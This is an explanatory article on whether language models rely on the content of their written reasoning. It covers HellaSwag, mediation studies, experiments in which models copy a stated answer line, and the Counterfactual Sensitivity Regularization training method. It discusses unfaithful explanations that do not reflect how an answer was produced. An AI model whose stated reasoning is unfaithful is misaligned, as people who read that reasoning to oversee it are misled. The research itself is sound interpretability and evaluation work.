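# Semantic perturbations of commonsense reasoning tasks as a test of whether language models use the content of their explanations

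## Commonsense questions, written explanations and the idea of the test

A semantic perturbation is an edit that changes the meaning of ordinary text, such as replacing a verb with its antonym or reversing a cause and its effect. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers use semantic perturbations to help show whether the answer depends on the content of that reasoning. If it does, changing the meaning of the reasoning should at least sometimes change the answer. This experiment is fairly easy to set up in arithmetic. It is much harder for questions about everyday events, which have answers that nearly everyone accepts but no fixed notation for reaching them.

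### Explanations and faithfulness

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then adds one. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, sometimes because the user's prompt asks for it. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have also trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. The resulting text, offered as the reasons for the answer, is called the explanation, or reasoning trace.

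An explanation can help a model reach its answer, because once written, it is part of the text from which the model computes that answer. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers can write down the partial products and use them in later steps. Without them, it would have to do the whole multiplication in the limited computation it performs before producing a single token.

A model that writes an explanation before its answer doesn't have to use the explanation to reach that answer. The question is still in the model's input, and the model may be able to answer from the question alone. In that case the explanation is just the kind of text that usually accompanies such an answer. Training doesn't obviously prevent this, because a developer can reward correct answers and explanations that people find clear and sensible without ever rewarding a match between the explanation and the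 computation behind the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which a reader can judge from the text alone. An explanation can be true, relevant and well argued but still unfaithful, if the model would have given the same answer for other reasons. If a model writes that 7 times 8 is 54 and uses the 54 to compute its final answer, its explanation is wrong but faithful, because the written error produced the wrong answer. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer is relying on that reasoning to be faithful, and its plausibility is no assurance that it is.

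Reading an explanation is therefore not enough to tell whether the model used its content, and nobody can yet trace a large model's full computation in terms that a person could compare with the explanation. This is why researchers are drawn to experiments that change something and observe the effect on the answer.

### A question about a dog and a bucket

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is an obvious place to run such experiments on commonsense reasoning. It is a well-known collection of about 70,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next. Each question has a context (a short opening description) and four endings, one of them marked correct. A model that guesses at random gets 25%.

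One of the paper's examples shows the format. The context begins "A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog ..." It then starts a third sentence with the word "She", and the four endings are different ways to finish that sentence. The comments after the endings explain them and are not part of the item.

- **A:** "rinses the bucket off with soap and blow dry the dog's head." The dog isn't wet yet, so there is nothing to dry.
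- **B:** "uses a hose to keep it from getting soapy." Nobody has put any soap on the dog.
- **C:** "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." This is the correct ending.
- **D:** "gets into a bath tub with the dog." The scene is outdoors, with a bucket, and this dog is unlikely to cooperate.

People find this easy. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is because a human reader connects the story to a model of the world in which the dog is dry, free of soap and unwilling to be bathed. C is correct because it is the most plausible of the four answers, but it isn't certain, since the woman might give up and go indoors. Being the most plausible is a weaker standard than an arithmetic answer has to meet.

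Here is an explanation that a model might write for this item. It is invented for illustration and does not come from any real model:

> The dog is trying to avoid the bath, so it will not stand still. The woman has a bucket, so she can still get some water on it. Because the dog wants to escape, it will run off as soon as it can. The answer is C.

The explanation picks out the relevant facts and leads to the right ending, but a model could arrive at C without using any of it. The word "again" in ending C fits with "running around" in the context, and a model might pick up on that match without representing anything about what dogs think of baths. Ending A has a grammatical slip ("blow dry" where the sentence needs "blow dries") that makes it look less like something a person wrote. The model may also have seen this item and its answer in its training data. In any of these cases, the sentence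 about avoiding the bath would be true but would have had no effect on the model's choice.

### How the wrong endings came about

HellaSwag's construction matters for what follows, because an experimenter who edits an item inherits endings that somebody else selected for another purpose.

The format goes back to the previous year, when Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a dataset of 113,000 questions, from pairs of consecutive video captions. The first caption and the subject of the second served as the context, and the rest of the second caption was the correct ending. Asking people to write the wrong endings was risky, because they tend to leave stylistic traces, known as annotation artifacts, that a model can learn to spot without understanding the question. So the team had a language model generate 1,023 candidate endings for each partial caption, then chose among them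 by a procedure called adversarial filtering.

The filtering works in rounds. In each round, the researchers split the data at random and train a classifier on the larger part to distinguish real endings from generated ones. They then run it on the rest and replace each generated ending that it easily identifies as fake with another that it rates as more likely to be real. After enough rounds, the classifier does little better than chance at distinguishing the remaining wrong endings from the real ones.

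This worked for a few months. People scored 88% on SWAG and the models of the day stayed below 60%, until Google's BERT, a language model released in 2018, passed 86%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the context, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it still scored 60.4%, which suggests that it was mostly detecting machine-written style.

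For HellaSwag they therefore repeated the procedure with stronger models. OpenAI's original GPT generated the wrong endings, and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, was the classifier they had to fool. The contexts came from ActivityNet Captions, a set of written descriptions of events in videos, and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The team collected 80,000 passages from WikiHow, along with their follow-up paragraphs. For both sources, the correct ending is the text that actually came next.

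Some of the generated endings that fooled BERT also fooled people. Right after filtering, human accuracy was only 60% on the video captions, compared with 93.5% on WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues attributed this to length, since the WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens and the video endings 13, so a generated video ending had far fewer chances to go wrong. They then showed crowd workers six endings at a time, one real and five generated, and replaced the generated ones that workers rated as realistic. After several rounds, human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%. The final dataset keeps the 25,000 video contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers most reliably preferred the real ending.

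An ending in HellaSwag is therefore labeled wrong for one particular context. The crowd workers checked that "gets into a bath tub with the dog" is a worse continuation than C when the dog is trying to avoid a bath. They had no reason to check whether it is also worse when the dog isn't, so an experimenter who rewrites the context can't assume that the original labels still hold.

### Where models stand on HellaSwag now

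When the dataset appeared, people scored 95.6% and the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. On the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues maintained until November 2024, Facebook's RoBERTa had reached 85.2% by July 2019, two months after the first entries. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, with ten solved examples in its prompt.

More recent scores are high but not always higher. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 88.0% for V4-Pro-Base and 85.7% for V4-Flash-Base, both with no solved examples. These are base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants, so the scores don't show that DeepSeek's systems are worse at common sense than GPT-4 was three years earlier. Scores also depend on how the question is asked. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, which also documents many flawed items in HellaSwag, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues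 (2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 32B in two ways. First, they attached each ending to the context separately and took the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. Second, they showed an instruction-trained version of the model all four endings together and asked for the number of the best one. Their figures work out at about 84% for the first method and 92% for the second.

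Neither method requires an explanation. In the first, the model writes nothing, and in the second, it only has to output a label. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model evaluations, includes a ready-made version of *HellaSwag* that doesn't require an explanation either. The prompt is to "Choose the most plausible continuation for the story" and reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. (According to the documentation, the model is nevertheless expected to generate reasoning steps, which a model trained to reason could do before its visible reply.) To study explanations, an experimenter has to change the set-up so that the model writes its reasons before its answer and the experimenter can inspect or edit them.

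High scores on HellaSwag provide plenty of correctly answered items for the test. But if a model can get around nine items in ten right by comparing probabilities, with no written reasoning, then it doesn't need an explanation to answer most items correctly. It may still use an explanation when there is one, but unused explanations could easily be common on HellaSwag, more so than in long calculations that a model can't complete without writing down the steps.

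### The idea of the test

The simplest version of the experiment uses arithmetic. Suppose an experimenter asks a model how many apples Ann has if she starts with 12 and buys 5 more. The first line below is the model's explanation with its answer. The second is the same explanation after the experimenter has replaced the plus with a minus and removed the answer so that the model has to fill it in.

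> 12 + 5, so Ann has 17 apples.
> 12 − 5, so Ann has …

If the model completes the second line with 7, its answer followed the edited explanation. If it writes 17, the answer probably came from the question, where Ann still buys apples. Plus and minus are operators here, meaning symbols whose replacement changes what follows from a step. In ordinary language, words such as "not", "because" and, in the dog's case, "avoid" have a similar effect. The commonsense version of the test changes one of these words and checks whether the model's chosen ending also changes, which is called a flip.

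The first difficulty is choosing the replacement word. Minus is by definition the opposite of plus, because subtracting 5 undoes adding 5, so the experimenter knows before running the test that an answer of 7 would count as following the edit. "Avoid" has several possible opposites, and they point to different endings, or to none of the four. A dog that is *not trying to avoid* a bath may be indifferent, or may just be running around for fun, and ending C still suits it quite well. If the dog is *trying to get* a bath, running away again is rather odd and the bath tub in D is perhaps the better choice, though the scene is still outdoors with a bucket. A dog that *puts up with* a bath probably wouldn't be running around at all, so that part of the sentence would need editing as well. A competent English speaker could defend any of these as the reverse of the original. Someone therefore has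 to decide what the edited sentence means and which ending it now supports, and reasonable people may decide differently.

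## What it means to use the content of an explanation

Suppose the experimenter chooses to reverse "avoid" in the explanation about the dog, and the model switches from ending C to ending D. The switch alone doesn't show that the model was using the reasoning, because an edit can change an answer in several other ways. That conclusion requires a definition of "using" that excludes them.

A model uses the content of an explanation if its answer depends on what the explanation means. Suppose the model and the question Q are fixed, and two explanations, E and E′, differ in meaning but have the same length and format and state the same answer or none. Let P(A | Q, E) be the probability that the model gives answer A after reading Q and E. The model is using the content if P(A | Q, E) and P(A | Q, E′) differ by more than they would if E′ only reworded E. In the dog's case, E might contain "the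 dog wants to escape" and E′ "the dog wants to stay", with "The answer is C" deleted from both.

Content use defined this way comes in degrees and can differ between sentences. A model might depend on the sentence about the dog and ignore the one about the bucket. An explanation may also be incompletely faithful even if the model uses its content. For example, the model might depend on the sentence about the dog and also on the match between "again" and "running around", which the explanation never mentions. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Their term "causal faithfulness" adds the requirement that the prediction depend on the generated reasoning, which is only possible if the model writes the reasoning first.

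### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question can influence the model's answer directly or through the explanation, which the model writes after reading the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes the direct route as a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning, and sets three requirements for a faithful explanation.

- Sufficiency: the explanation is enough to determine the answer. In their notation H(A | C) is low, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer A for someone who has read the chain of thought C.
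- Completeness: once C is known, the prompt P provides almost no further information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the explanation changes the answer.

A model uses the content of its explanation if its answer depends on what the explanation means. This is a kind of necessity, and it is easy to confuse with sufficiency, which only requires that the explanation be enough to predict the answer. Anyone who reads the explanation about the dog can predict that the model will answer C, even if the model picked C because of the word "again". A test of content use therefore has to change the explanation's meaning and check whether the answer changes.

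*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) does this with causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. One of its commonsense questions was "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" GPT-4 wrote an explanation in which one god rules the sea and the other fire. A second version of the question replaced Vulcan with Neptune, and in its explanation both gods rule the sea. The indirect effect is the loss of accuracy when only the explanation is swapped, and the direct effect is the loss when only the question is swapped. On StrategyQA, the dataset this question comes from, GPT-4's indirect effect was 40 points and its direct effect 22, so both the explanation and the question affected its answers.

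The Poseidon example also has a weakness, because the swapped explanation is about Neptune while the question still asks about Vulcan. A model that keeps answering "no" may be using the explanation's content, including the fact that it concerns a different god.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same method to hints, measuring how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. A model can therefore use an explanation that leaves out something important about how the explanation came about.

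How much each route matters can vary sharply between tasks, even for one model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on long additions and on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. When they randomly replaced numbers in the model's reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 76.4% on addition, but from 74.2% to 1.8% on GSM8K. When they instead left the reasoning alone and added a wrong suggestion to the instructions, along the lines of "I think the correct answer is" and a number, accuracy fell to 22.8% on addition but barely changed on GSM8K (74.6%). Bao and colleagues call the GSM8K pattern a causal chain and the addition pattern a common cause, because in the latter the instructions produce both the explanation and the answer, with no link between the two. In other cases, both the instructions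 and the explanation affect the answer (full connection), or neither does (isolation).

A follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to the causal chain, while distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's output, did not. DeepSeek-R1's score on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8% when the researchers randomized the reasoning steps it wrote out before its answer. It still scored 99.4% when they randomized only the long "thinking" text that came before those steps, so an experimenter who edited only the thinking would have concluded that R1 does not use its reasoning.

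HellaSwag is likely to be a difficult case because models can answer its questions so well without using an explanation. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that models depended less on an intermediate reasoning structure when they could solve the task without it. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, they averaged 0.82 without the structure, apparently because they could infer the verdict directly from the claim and the evidence.

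### Extra text, true text and copied answers

An explanation can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the explanation's content. The clearest evidence comes from filler, such as dots or counting, written in place of reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the open model Kimi K2.5 received examples and an instruction not to reason in words. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering, and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Dots have no content to use, so presumably they help because the model computes something at every position in the text, and more positions allow more computation before the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits this account because the model hadn't yet read the problem.

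So if a model does worse without its explanation, that alone doesn't show that it uses the explanation's content. But extra length seems to matter much less once a model is reasoning in words. Wang and Reid (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026) sampled many solutions to the same problem from each of 25 models, then paired a short solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition math problems were half a percentage point less accurate, practically no difference. Where longer solutions did help, the useful additions tended to be checks of the result. In a separate experiment with all the numbers masked, fuller prose improved accuracy, but filler of the same length did not.

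Whether an explanation is true is also separate from whether the model uses its content. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, altered the worked examples in a prompt and then asked Google's PaLM-62B whether sentences about sports were plausible. The model got 71.1% right when the examples contained no reasoning and 93.7% when they did. Replacing the activities with the word "ACTIVITY" made almost no difference (92.1%). Invented players and absurd claims, such as "Juggling the paper cups is part of basketball", cut accuracy to 79.7%, which was still better than with no reasoning. This experiment concerns the examples, not the model's own explanation of the question, but it shows that a text can help without being true. A model can also use false content, as in the earlier example of the model that used 54 for 7 times 8, and it can leave a true and persuasive step unused.

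The remaining case is copying. The sample explanation ends with "The answer is C", and a model can take C from that line without depending on anything before it. The model would still be using the explanation in a loose sense, but the definition excludes copying because the experiment is meant to test whether the reasons matter.

### What would have to be true

The argument from a flip to "the model used the content" has five premises, each with an assumption behind it.

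1. The experimenter changed the meaning of a reason and nothing else that could affect the answer. This assumes that the edited text is as fluent and coherent as the original.
2. The answer changed because the meaning did. This assumes that rewording the reason, without changing its meaning, would have left the answer alone.
3. The new answer is the one that the edited reason supports. This assumes that someone could work out beforehand which ending that is.
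4. The model did not get the new answer from a line that states it. This assumes that the explanation has no such line, or that the edit didn't touch it.
5. The model treats an edited explanation much as it treats one it has just written. This assumes that the edit doesn't put it in an unfamiliar situation.

If all five hold, the model used that reason, at least in part, to reach its original answer.

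The argument from no flip to "the model did not use the content" needs different premises.

1. The edited reason supports a different answer. This assumes a real reversal, which *not trying to avoid* was not.
2. Nothing else in the explanation supports the original answer. This assumes that the reasons don't overlap, though people often give two reasons where one would do.
3. A model that was using the explanation would have followed the edited reason. This assumes that it wouldn't notice the edit and repair it from the question.
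4. Any influence would have been strong enough to change the chosen answer. This assumes that a flip is a sensitive enough measure.

The last assumption is doubtful even without an experiment. Siegel and colleagues, who edit questions instead of explanations, object to counting only changes in the top answer, because a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can then count as an effect while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% doesn't. If the edit lowers the model's confidence in ending C from 95% to 60%, C is still the top answer, but the edit clearly had an effect.

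It is also harder to draw a conclusion when the answer doesn't flip, because one good flip is enough to show that a reason had some influence, while showing that the reason was not used means ruling out every influence it could have had. A model may also weigh the explanation against the question and give the question more weight, in which case its answer stays the same even though it used the content.

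### When the model copies the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested the assumption about copying. Solutions in GSM8K typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, the questions with their correct solutions and asked for the answers. It got 97% right. Garcia then corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping operators, adding 1 to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21%.

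The last third also contains the answer line, so the original loss of accuracy does not by itself show that the model depends on the final steps of the reasoning. Garcia removed that line from matched examples, kept the rest of the reasoning and repeated the test. Accuracy then fell only from 96% to 92% when the last third was wrong, so most of the original loss had come from the stated answer.

The model must still have been getting the answer from the remaining text when the answer line was removed, because it got only 6% right from the question alone. That could involve some copying, since a solution whose last calculation ends in "= 24" contains the answer even without a separate answer line.

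The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the answer line. When Garcia tried three neutral sentences on 500 questions, accuracy before any corruption ranged from 61% to 75%. One of them, which ended "Let me verify this computation", led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to put a stray minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. The overall pattern still holds. On 76 questions that the 7B model got right both with the answer line and with a neutral sentence in its place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 without it.

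Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The percentages are correct answers.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the answer line is correct (the top two rows), correct reasoning changes the score by only 1 to 5 points, which Garcia takes as the overall effect of reasoning. But when the answer line is wrong (the bottom two rows), correct reasoning raises the smaller model's score by 38 points and the larger model's by about 31. So both models used the reasoning some of the time, even when the answer line contradicted it, though the answer line influenced them more.

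The effect of the wrong answer depends on its position. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header above the question, the 7B model gave that answer 2% of the time, down from 59%. The effect also depends on what the final sentence says, because in another test an empty sentence at the end never produced the wrong answer in 100 trials.

To test whether a model relies more on its own reasoning than on someone else's, Garcia took 147 problems that the 3B model had solved correctly and added a line with a wrong answer to the model's own steps. The model gave that wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with ready-made solutions (63%). Yet the model does seem to need its steps while it is writing them. When Garcia stopped it after the first step and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after a full solution. The copying happens when a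 model reads a finished explanation, as it does in an editing experiment.

### Larger models and commonsense questions

Larger models copy a wrong answer less often. When correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5 gave the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Other 14-billion-parameter models did so more often. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time on a version with a more forceful wrong ending. Qwen 2.5 32B still got 93% right, despite the wrong answer line, on the 70 of 100 questions that it couldn't solve without the written solution, so already knowing the answers doesn't fully explain its result.

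Removing the answer line also shrinks the loss from corrupting the last third, from 17 points to 2 at 14B. At 32B, without the line, corrupting any one third caused a loss of at most 2 points. Garcia takes this as a sign that the 32B model works from the reasoning itself. The model could equally be repairing the corrupted steps, since that would also keep the loss small.

Garcia repeated the main tests on Qwen 2.5-3B with 150 commonsense items. The items covered social, temporal, spatial, causal and counterfactual reasoning, and their answers were words or phrases, such as "grateful" or "the fire grows". The last step of each explanation stated the answer, and the step before it gave supporting reasoning.

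| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | 82% |
| Next-to-last step corrupted | 83% |
| Last step corrupted | 29% |
| Last step replaced with a neutral sentence | 32% |
| Last step deleted | 35% |
| Question only | 9% |

Corrupting the step that contained the answer lowered the score by 53 points, but corrupting the reasoning just before it caused no measurable drop. When Garcia kept the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer to a wrong one, the model gave that wrong answer 76% of the time, and the 7B model did so 66% of the time. So copying isn't limited to numbers, and a model's answer to a commonsense question can change solely because the answer line changed.

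In the table, the model scored 35% with the last step deleted and 9% with no explanation, so the reasoning may have been useful. Garcia corrupted the supporting step only when the explanation still contained the correct answer, which the model could copy. A more informative test of content use would delete the answer and then corrupt the reasoning, but Garcia didn't run it on these items. The items also differ from those in HellaSwag. A score of 9% is far below chance for a question with four options, so the model presumably had to produce the answer in its own words. A stated answer is much more useful in that case than it is to a model that can see all four endings and usually picks the right one unaided.

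Garcia limits the main claims to explanations that end with an explicit answer line and to open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. The commonsense results come only from the 3B and 7B models, the sizes at which copying is strongest. Results may be quite different for explanations in other formats. Garcia also wrote 60 synthetic problems whose solutions define the important quantities early and never restate the answer. On these, corrupting the first third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. With no answer line to copy, the model depended heavily on the part that defined the quantities.

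In the dog and bucket example, deleting "The answer is C" before editing the explanation may not be enough. The sentence before it reads "Because the dog wants to escape, it will run off as soon as it can", and the second half nearly gives the answer, since ending C has the dog running away again. If the experimenter changes that half to "it will climb into the tub" and the model switches to D, the model may just have matched the new wording to the ending that mentions a tub. It is safer to remove the prediction about what the dog will do and edit what the dog wants.

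## From swapped operators to swapped meanings

In *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) swap operators, such as a plus for a minus, both to train models and to test them. Their training method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), edits a model's reasoning and penalizes the model if its answer stays the same. They designed CSR for problems with clear operators, such as arithmetic, and then tried it on HellaSwag, where they first had to decide which words count as operators.

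### How the training works

In one example from GSM8K, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons for 2 dollars each, and the model has to work out how much money she has left. Training on a question like this takes five steps.

1. The model reads the question, X, and writes a reasoning trace, T, which ends with "20 − 8 = 12". It then gives every possible answer a probability. P(Y|T,X) stands for these probabilities, with Y for the answer.
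2. An editor, which in the main version of the method is a small separate model, swaps an operator. The new trace, T′, ends with "20 + 8 = 12".
3. A program called a verifier checks that the edit has made the reasoning invalid. If it hasn't, the example counts only toward ordinary training.
4. The model reads the question with T′ in place of T and again gives every answer a probability, P(Y|T′,X).
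5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it gives correct answers and so that the two sets of probabilities differ.

The quantity that the algorithm tries to make small is the loss, L:

L = L_task − λ · KL(P(Y|T,X) || P(Y|T′,X))

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because of the minus sign, a larger divergence makes the loss smaller. The number λ (lambda), usually 0.5, sets how much the divergence counts. Written out in full, with y running over the possible answers, the divergence is

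KL = Σ P(y|T,X) · log [P(y|T,X) / P(y|T′,X)]

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that Jessie's question has only three possible answers: 12, 28 and 8. The probabilities below are invented.

| | 12 | 28 | 8 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 90% | 5% | 5% | |
| Edited trace, model keeps its answer | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Edited trace, model switches to 28 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 1.84 |
| Edited trace, model switches to 8 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 1.84 |

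The last two rows have the same divergence, although 28 is the sum of 20 and 8, while 8 is only the price of the crayons. CSR trains the model to abandon its original answer after the edit, but not to adopt the answer that the edited reasoning supports, even in arithmetic, where a program could easily compute it.

The divergence also has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the probability of 12 after the edit approaches zero, so the objective can heavily reward extreme reactions to edits. Shihab and colleagues smooth very small probabilities to limit this, and they found that λ has to stay moderate. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.5% to 76.8%, and the model changed its answer after fewer edits. They also tried a different objective that rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible after an edit, which made the model more sensitive but reduced accuracy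 more.

Running the model a second time on every edited trace would nearly double the compute needed for training. The paper's more efficient version starts with ordinary training, adds the CSR term later and applies it only to the last 30% of the operators in a trace. This adds about 9% to the compute and works almost as well.

### Two scores and the arithmetic result

Shihab and colleagues measure the effect with Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS), the share of correctly answered questions on which the answer flips after a meaning-changing edit:

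COS = (1/n) · Σ 1[ŷ(Xᵢ, Tᵢ′) ≠ ŷ(Xᵢ, Tᵢ)]

Here n is the number of questions the model answers correctly with its original trace, i runs over those questions, and ŷ is the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if false, so the sum counts the flips.

A model that changed its answer whenever anyone touched its reasoning would have a perfect COS. The Semantic Invariance Score (SIS) is there to catch this. It uses a reworded trace, T″, which means the same as the original, and counts the answers that stay put:

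SIS = (1/n) · Σ 1[ŷ(Xᵢ, Tᵢ″) = ŷ(Xᵢ, Tᵢ)]

A model that uses the content of its explanations should score well on both. Like the loss, however, COS counts a flip the same way whether the answer switches from 12 to 8 or from 12 to 28.

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, CSR raised COS on GSM8K from 21.3% to 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model without CSR would get 754 right and flip on about 161 of those. With CSR, it would get 748 right, six fewer, but flip on about 663 of them.

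### Verbs in place of plus signs

The method needs a way to tell whether an edit has changed what follows, and this gets harder as the material gets closer to ordinary language. In computer code, the editor might change "<" to "<=", and the edit counts only if the program then fails one of its tests. In formal logic, a small program can check whether the edited proof still reaches its conclusion. HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, and the editor often replaces the person or thing that links the two. These questions have no symbol to invert, but the replacement still has a fairly definite consequence because it leads to the wrong document.

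A HellaSwag item has no equation or proof, and often nothing that links one fact to another. So for a pilot study in the first version of the paper, Shihab and colleagues treated the key verbs of the context as operators. They replaced these verbs with antonyms from WordNet, a database of how English words relate in meaning, changing "enters" to "exits", for example. The first two rows below give their results, and the other rows convert those results into numbers of questions.

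| | Without CSR | With CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| COS | 12.1% | 37.5% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 questions | 853 | 845 |
| Of these, flips after the edit | about 103 | about 317 |
| Of these, no flip | about 750 | about 528 |

CSR roughly tripled the number of flips but reduced the number of correct answers by eight. The gain of 25 points is much smaller than the 67 points on GSM8K, and even with CSR the model kept its answer on most of the items it had got right.

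The GSM8K experiment edits the model's reasoning, while the pilot edits the context, which is part of the question. An answer in the pilot can therefore flip without involving an explanation, so the table doesn't show the GSM8K result on a smaller scale. The pilot has no SIS either, so we can't tell how many of the 317 flips would have happened if the researchers had replaced "enters" with "walks into". We also don't know how many answers should have flipped, because an antonym doesn't always make a different ending the best one.

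One of the paper's failure analyses suggests another reason for the smaller gain. Shihab and colleagues sorted 2,847 CSR failures from across all their tasks. They attributed 19% to edits that were grammatical but made no sense, which the model ignored, and found these mainly in open-ended tasks. Swapping an arithmetic operator is unlikely to produce nonsense, since 20 + 8 is as valid an expression as 20 − 8, but a similar edit to a story can make it incoherent, as when someone exits a room and then sits down at the table in it.

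### A second set of operators

A later version of the paper replaces the verbs used as HellaSwag operators with causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore", markers of time and order such as "before" and "finally", and entities (the people, places and objects in the text). Shihab and colleagues compared three ways of finding these operators. The first two were defining them by hand and searching for patterns. For the third, they trained a classifier to pick out the words that change the model's output most when altered, then grouped those words automatically.

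| How they found the operators | COS | Accuracy | Number of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by hand | 52.1% | 75.9% | 28 |
| Pattern matching | 47.8% | 75.5% | 21 |
| Learned | 44.2% | 75.1% | 31 |

The learned operators do worst, which is a little surprising because the classifier is meant to find words whose replacement changes the model's output, and such changes raise COS. But the classifier also picks out more words that don't matter to the reasoning, and the three methods rank in the same order on precision as on COS.

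The rise from 37.5% in the pilot to 52.1% doesn't establish an improvement, because too much else changed between the versions.

- There is no baseline. The table gives no COS or accuracy on HellaSwag for a model without CSR, and the pilot's 12.1% can't fill the gap, since it comes from replacing verbs.
- The text under edit seems to have changed. The pilot edits the context, but the later version counts an average of 2.7 operators "per trace". It explains how to extract the model's answer for five other datasets and leaves out HellaSwag.
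- Accuracy is almost nine points lower than in the pilot (75.9% against 84.5%), with no explanation.
- The number of operators doesn't add up. The description lists 12 temporal connectives, 8 sequence words and 18 causal phrases. That makes 38 before counting a single person, place or object, yet the table gives 28 for the set defined by hand.
- There is still no SIS for HellaSwag, although there is one for other tasks.

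Some of these may be errors in the writing rather than in the experiments. Still, only the pilot includes before-and-after results for HellaSwag.

The new operators may also miss the words that matter most. In the sample explanation about the dog and the bucket, "because" would count as an operator, and perhaps "dog" and "bucket" as objects. "Avoid" and "escape" would count as neither, though they give the reason for choosing ending C. If someone replaced "because" with "although", readers would still understand that the dog dislikes baths.

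Other tasks in the later version do have baselines, which give some idea of where HellaSwag might belong. "Standard training" here means training on the task without CSR.

| Task | COS, standard training | COS, CSR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 22.4% | 85.1% | 62.7 |
| ProofWriter (formal deduction) | 19.8% | 82.3% | 62.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 18.5% | 79.2% | 60.7 |
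| HotpotQA (facts from two documents) | 25.1% | 84.6% | 59.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 28.7% | 67.3% | 38.6 |
| Natural Questions (with retrieved passages) | 18.3% | 34.9% | 16.6 |
| PersonaChat (conversation) | 28.4% | 41.7% | 13.3 |
| ROCStories (short everyday stories) | 24.1% | 36.8% | 12.7 |
| HellaSwag | not given | 52.1% | unknown |

The gains shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, roughly as it gets harder to state what an edit implies. HotpotQA's texts are in ordinary English, but its gain is close to arithmetic's, which suggests that the difficulty isn't ordinary language as such. In both tasks, an edit has a definite consequence. ROCStories has the smallest gain, and it is probably the task in the table most similar to HellaSwag, since both are about what people do next in familiar situations.

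The researchers narrowed their claim when they revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Causal Consistency Regularization* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025). The new abstract doesn't mention HellaSwag and recommends the method for mathematics, formal logic and code, "where operators are well-defined and verifiable".

### Is 28 a better answer than 12?

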